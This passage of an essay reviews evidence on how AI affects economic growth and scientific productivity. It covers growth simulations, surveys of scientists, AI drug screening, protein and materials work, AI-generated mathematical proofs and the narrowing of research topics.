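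Jones and Tonetti accept that AI could eventually make growth explode, but they expect "weak links", tasks that hold back the rest, to delay this for a long time. They estimated how automation contributed to past American growth, then simulated a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In the simulation, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Even so, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.

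In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If even a few such tasks remain, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them.

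Jones and Tonetti say their numbers are preliminary, and two of their assumptions deserve caution. They assume that tasks depend on one another more strongly than in Benjamin Jones's example, which by itself slows the acceleration. They also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Halving the resulting rate of automation for the private business sector lowered their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

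The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will automate the last human tasks, and whether it will automate all of them. Growth figures may not settle this question soon. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 percent of tasks.

### Early evidence from scientists

Codreanu and colleagues, a team led from Google and Google DeepMind that included researchers at MIT and elsewhere, looked for signs of these effects in scientists' work. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed more than 600 scientists, then sorted all three kinds of data by scientific task. Scientists used general language models mainly for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions,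 simulations and generating data. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day.

The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Someone who can do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours would produce about a fifth more if they used the saved time equally well. In the worked example, a one-off rise in α of that size would lift growth from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent at first and eventually leave output 6 to 7 percent higher.

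Even this modest estimate may be too high. The 7-hour figure comes from scientists' own reports, not from a comparison with similar scientists who did not use AI. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall notes that the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI. Checking AI outputs also takes time. Of those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 percent more than a quarter.

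The saved hours also help some stages of research more than others. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Benjamin Jones's model predicts this when AI makes ideas easier to propose but not to test. A longer backlog still has some value if AI helps scientists choose better ideas to test first. But the scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which makes it less likely that AI is opening new fields.

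Automated laboratories could relieve the bottleneck. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories, told Hall that automated ones can still run only a limited range of experiments, "mostly some chemistry experiments". Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

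## What AI has done in fields that depend on prediction

In much research, most attempts fail. A chemist looking for a drug may test thousands of compounds before one works, so the cost of a discovery depends largely on the number of failures. Cockburn and colleagues expected deep learning to reduce that number by predicting which attempts were worth making. They thought laboratories would then spend less on highly skilled labour and more on AI.

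Suppose, for illustration, that testing a compound costs $100 and one compound in 1,000 is a hit, meaning that it acts on the target. A hit then costs $100,000 on average. If a model chooses the compounds and one in 50 is a hit, the average cost per hit falls by 95 percent, to $5,000, not counting the cost of running the model. But if screening makes up 5 percent of the total cost of developing the drug, the total falls by only 4.75 percent.

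The saving would be much larger if the compounds selected with the model also did better in clinical trials. If, in another invented example, trials cost $100 million per compound and one compound in ten succeeds, each successful drug costs $1 billion in trials. Raising the success rate to one in five would save $500 million per drug, far more than any improvement in screening would.

Prediction helps most when researchers have many past examples to train a model on and can state exactly what they are looking for. They also need an inexpensive way to check the model's suggestions, because most may still be wrong, as 49 out of 50 are in the screening example.

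### Drug discovery

The main example in the 2019 chapter is Atomwise, a start-up whose neural network, AtomNet, predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. When Cockburn and his co-authors wrote, nobody had brought a drug to market with such methods. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (Wallach, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) reports how AtomNet performed on 318 proteins, 22 in the company's own projects and 296 in projects with academic laboratories. AtomNet ranked millions or billions of compounds from catalogues, and laboratories tested a small selection of the highest-ranked.

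| | Atomwise's own projects | Academic projects |
|---|---|---|
| Target proteins | 22 | 296 |
| Compounds tested per protein, on average | 440 | 85 |
| Projects with at least one hit | 91% | 73% |
| Average hit rate | 6.7% | 5.5% |

Wallach and colleagues put the usual hit rate of high-throughput screening, in which machines test very large collections of compounds, at between 0.001 and 0.151 percent. They report a hit rate of 7.6 percent for the academic projects, but that leaves out the 81 projects that found nothing. The academic hits also came from tests at a single dose. Laboratories retested hits from 49 projects at several doses and confirmed only about half. If the same were true of the other projects, roughly 3 percent of the compounds were real hits, still almost twenty times the top of the usual range.

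The results also bear on Matthew Mitchell's suggestion that machine learning is a sophisticated kind of mimicry. For 70 percent of the academic targets, AtomNet's training data included no active molecule for that protein or any close relative. The hit rate for those targets was 5.3 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for the rest. The researchers also excluded compounds that closely resembled known ones, so the hits were not just variations on old drugs.

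However, this was a company's study of its own product, and nobody screened the same compounds by the older method for comparison. Finding a hit is also an early step in developing a drug. In September 2023, Atomwise announced its first development candidate, a pill that blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammatory diseases. TYK2 had been the company's most successful target, with 34 percent of the 189 compounds tested confirmed as hits. Atomwise has since become Numerion Labs. An undated company profile, The Web Radar's *Numerion Labs*, still describes the company as "preclinical", which normally means a company has no drug in human trials.

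Other companies have gone further, with mixed results. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI drugs have reached clinical trials, but those that have tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1. That advantage may not last, because phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, while later phases test whether it works, which depends on whether researchers chose the right target. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

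It is unclear whether any AI-discovered drug had won approval by late 2026, partly because companies use the term "AI-discovered" for drugs with very different amounts of AI involvement. Investors remain optimistic. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026 to move its drugs towards clinical trials. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports the funding but is highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, because so much of biology remains unknown. If Dogum is right, better screening will save money early in drug development but do little to prevent the most expensive failures.

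### Proteins and materials

Structural biology was unusually well suited to prediction. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, could learn from a large public collection of known structures. The target was clear, and researchers could check predictions against structures that laboratories had already determined. AlphaFold's accuracy earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, but accuracy alone does not show how much more biologists discover with it.

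In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) treated each noun that appeared regularly in paper abstracts as an idea and tracked when ideas appeared and disappeared. They mainly studied computer science, where each breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas that later faded. They found the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold and after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules.

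This pattern resembles a level effect, but the measure identifies new ideas by new vocabulary. A biologist who used AlphaFold to solve a hundred structures and described them all in familiar words would add nothing to the count. The improved version of AlphaFold that biologists widely adopted dates only from 2021, so there has also been little time to see what follows the first burst.

The best-known evidence from materials science has been discredited. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described an experiment at a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in randomly ordered waves. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Economists cited the paper widely because the subject lacks randomised trials in working laboratories. In May 2025, MIT,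 where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. None of the paper's results can therefore count as evidence, including the reassuring one that AI made discoveries more original.

The remaining evidence is weaker. *AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, describes how Microsoft searched for a new battery electrolyte. AI models narrowed 32.6 million hypothetical materials to about 500,000. Microsoft then combined the models with physics simulations to narrow these to about 150, and used AI predictions and expert criteria to choose 18 for the laboratory. Scientists made and tested the leading candidate, and the process took less than nine months instead of the usual years. This example shows that the method can work, but a company is more likely to publicise a successful search than a failed one.

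Acharya and colleagues also studied innovation more broadly, using data on 2,600 listed American firms from 2011 to 2021. They compared firms that had installed AI products with firms that had not yet installed them. After installing AI, firms obtained more patents, their patents received more citations, and their inventors became more productive. Total factor productivity at these firms rose by about 9 percent relative to the others, although part of that gap came from a decline among firms without AI.

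This is some of the more direct evidence that AI raises research productivity, but firms that adopted AI also spent more on research, which would bring more patents even without better tools. The records also show only that a firm installed an AI product, not whether its researchers used it.

### Mathematics

By 2026, AI had produced some of its most striking results in mathematics, even though famous open problems have no collection of solved cases from which a model could simply predict the answer. Mathematicians do have a clear target for these problems.

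The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described several AI results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open for more than twenty years. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast method can do it. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that month, covering 372 families of results.

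*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* attributes such speed to the problem, the possible solutions and the decisive checks all being things a computer can handle, without waiting for a laboratory. OpenAI also produced a version of the Unique Games proof for Lean, a program that accepts each step only if it follows from explicit rules. Lean belongs to the symbolic tradition in AI, which Cockburn and colleagues thought had stalled and would have little further impact. They may have been right that rules alone would not make many discoveries, but rules have proved very useful for checking what learning systems find.

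These results also make one of the chapter's premises out of date. In 2017, Cockburn and his co-authors were right to say that recent AI systems solved narrow problems, such as recognising faces or playing Go, and needed a lot of human planning. A system that proves major theorems on different subjects is not narrow in that sense. It also does more than rank candidates by how well similar ones have performed. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

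Mathematics therefore supports the claim that AI can be a method of invention, though not in the way the chapter describes. It is weaker evidence about economic growth, because most theorems have no immediate commercial use, and a factory or a hospital cannot check a new idea as easily as Lean can check a proof.

### Theory, careers and private data

Cockburn and his co-authors worried that accurate predictions might make researchers less interested in causes. They imagined a deep learning system that discovered the double helix from X-ray images of DNA. The structure would be correct, but probably only a person with a broader knowledge of biology would notice that it suggested a mechanism for heredity.

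Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners made a related argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

The two warnings differ because a predicted structure comes without an explanation, while a proof contains a full argument that people can study. Mathematicians can still learn from an AI proof if they have the time and incentive to work through it, but this is harder when hundreds of manuscripts arrive at once. The double-helix example is also dated, because it assumes a system trained only on X-ray images. A language model also trained on genetics might make the connection to heredity itself.

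The chapter warned that AI could "break science" in some fields, because fewer people may invest in the long training that leads to the research frontier if laboratories replace skilled technical staff. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences applied AI. Teams on AI papers averaged 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 on other papers. The difference was much smaller for established scientists, with 3.6 on AI papers and 4.0 on others.

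Junior scientists who did use AI seemed to benefit. They led a research project after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for others. Teams were also smaller. Both findings are the opposite of what Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge predicts. AI may be reducing the specialist help a project needs. But computational projects may always have needed fewer people than laboratory work, and ambitious young scientists may be more likely to choose AI. The long-term danger is that a field with fewer junior places will have fewer experts who can judge whether the AI is right.

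There is less evidence so far that private data has let large companies shut out rivals. AlphaFold learned from public data. Acharya and colleagues found that AI's effect on innovation was no stronger in large firms than in small ones, and was generally strongest in firms with a narrow range of business. They suggest that such firms have more consistent data, which may matter more than the amount. However, their sample ends in 2021 and includes only publicly listed companies.

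Computing power may now be as much of a barrier as data. Wallach and colleagues report that each of Atomwise's own screens needed more than 40,000 processors and 3,500 graphics chips, which a university laboratory could not easily match. However, the academic projects show that a company can share its screening results without giving away the system.

### Are researchers studying fewer topics?

Several studies suggest that AI draws researchers towards the same fields, although a new method of invention should open new ones. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. To measure this, the researchers represented each paper as a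 point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured the spread of random samples. The spread was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of subfields.

The 4.63 percent figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so the figure does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. More worryingly, Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data largely explained which topics scientists used AI to study, while a topic's importance to funders explained almost nothing. If AI makes data-rich questions easier to study, researchers may neglect questions that nobody has collected data on yet.

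*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and receive more citations, especially when researchers adapt the technique to their own field. By contrast, Bianchini and his co-authors found lower novelty in health science up to 2018. Individual papers can become more novel even as coverage narrows. For example, a hundred teams may each find something new about the same well-documented protein while nobody studies its neighbours.

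The narrowing is clearest in computer science. Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unequally researchers' attention was spread across keywords. On a scale where 0 means perfectly equal, inequality stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It then rose to 0.33. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 percent, and more than half of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI.

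*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also finds that computer science papers have become more alike, but it describes a steady trend that began well before language models and may have slowed slightly since 2021. Other sciences remained diverse in their topics, so computer science may be a poor guide to them. Computer science studies AI as well as using it, and its researchers may have moved into AI simply because they could make the most progress there.

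Lu and colleagues accept that such concentration can be efficient while a successful approach is still producing discoveries. But they worry that if nearly everyone in a field works on the current favourite, the field may have fewer alternatives to turn to when progress slows. Neural networks, for example, were a minority interest for decades before they became the leading approach.
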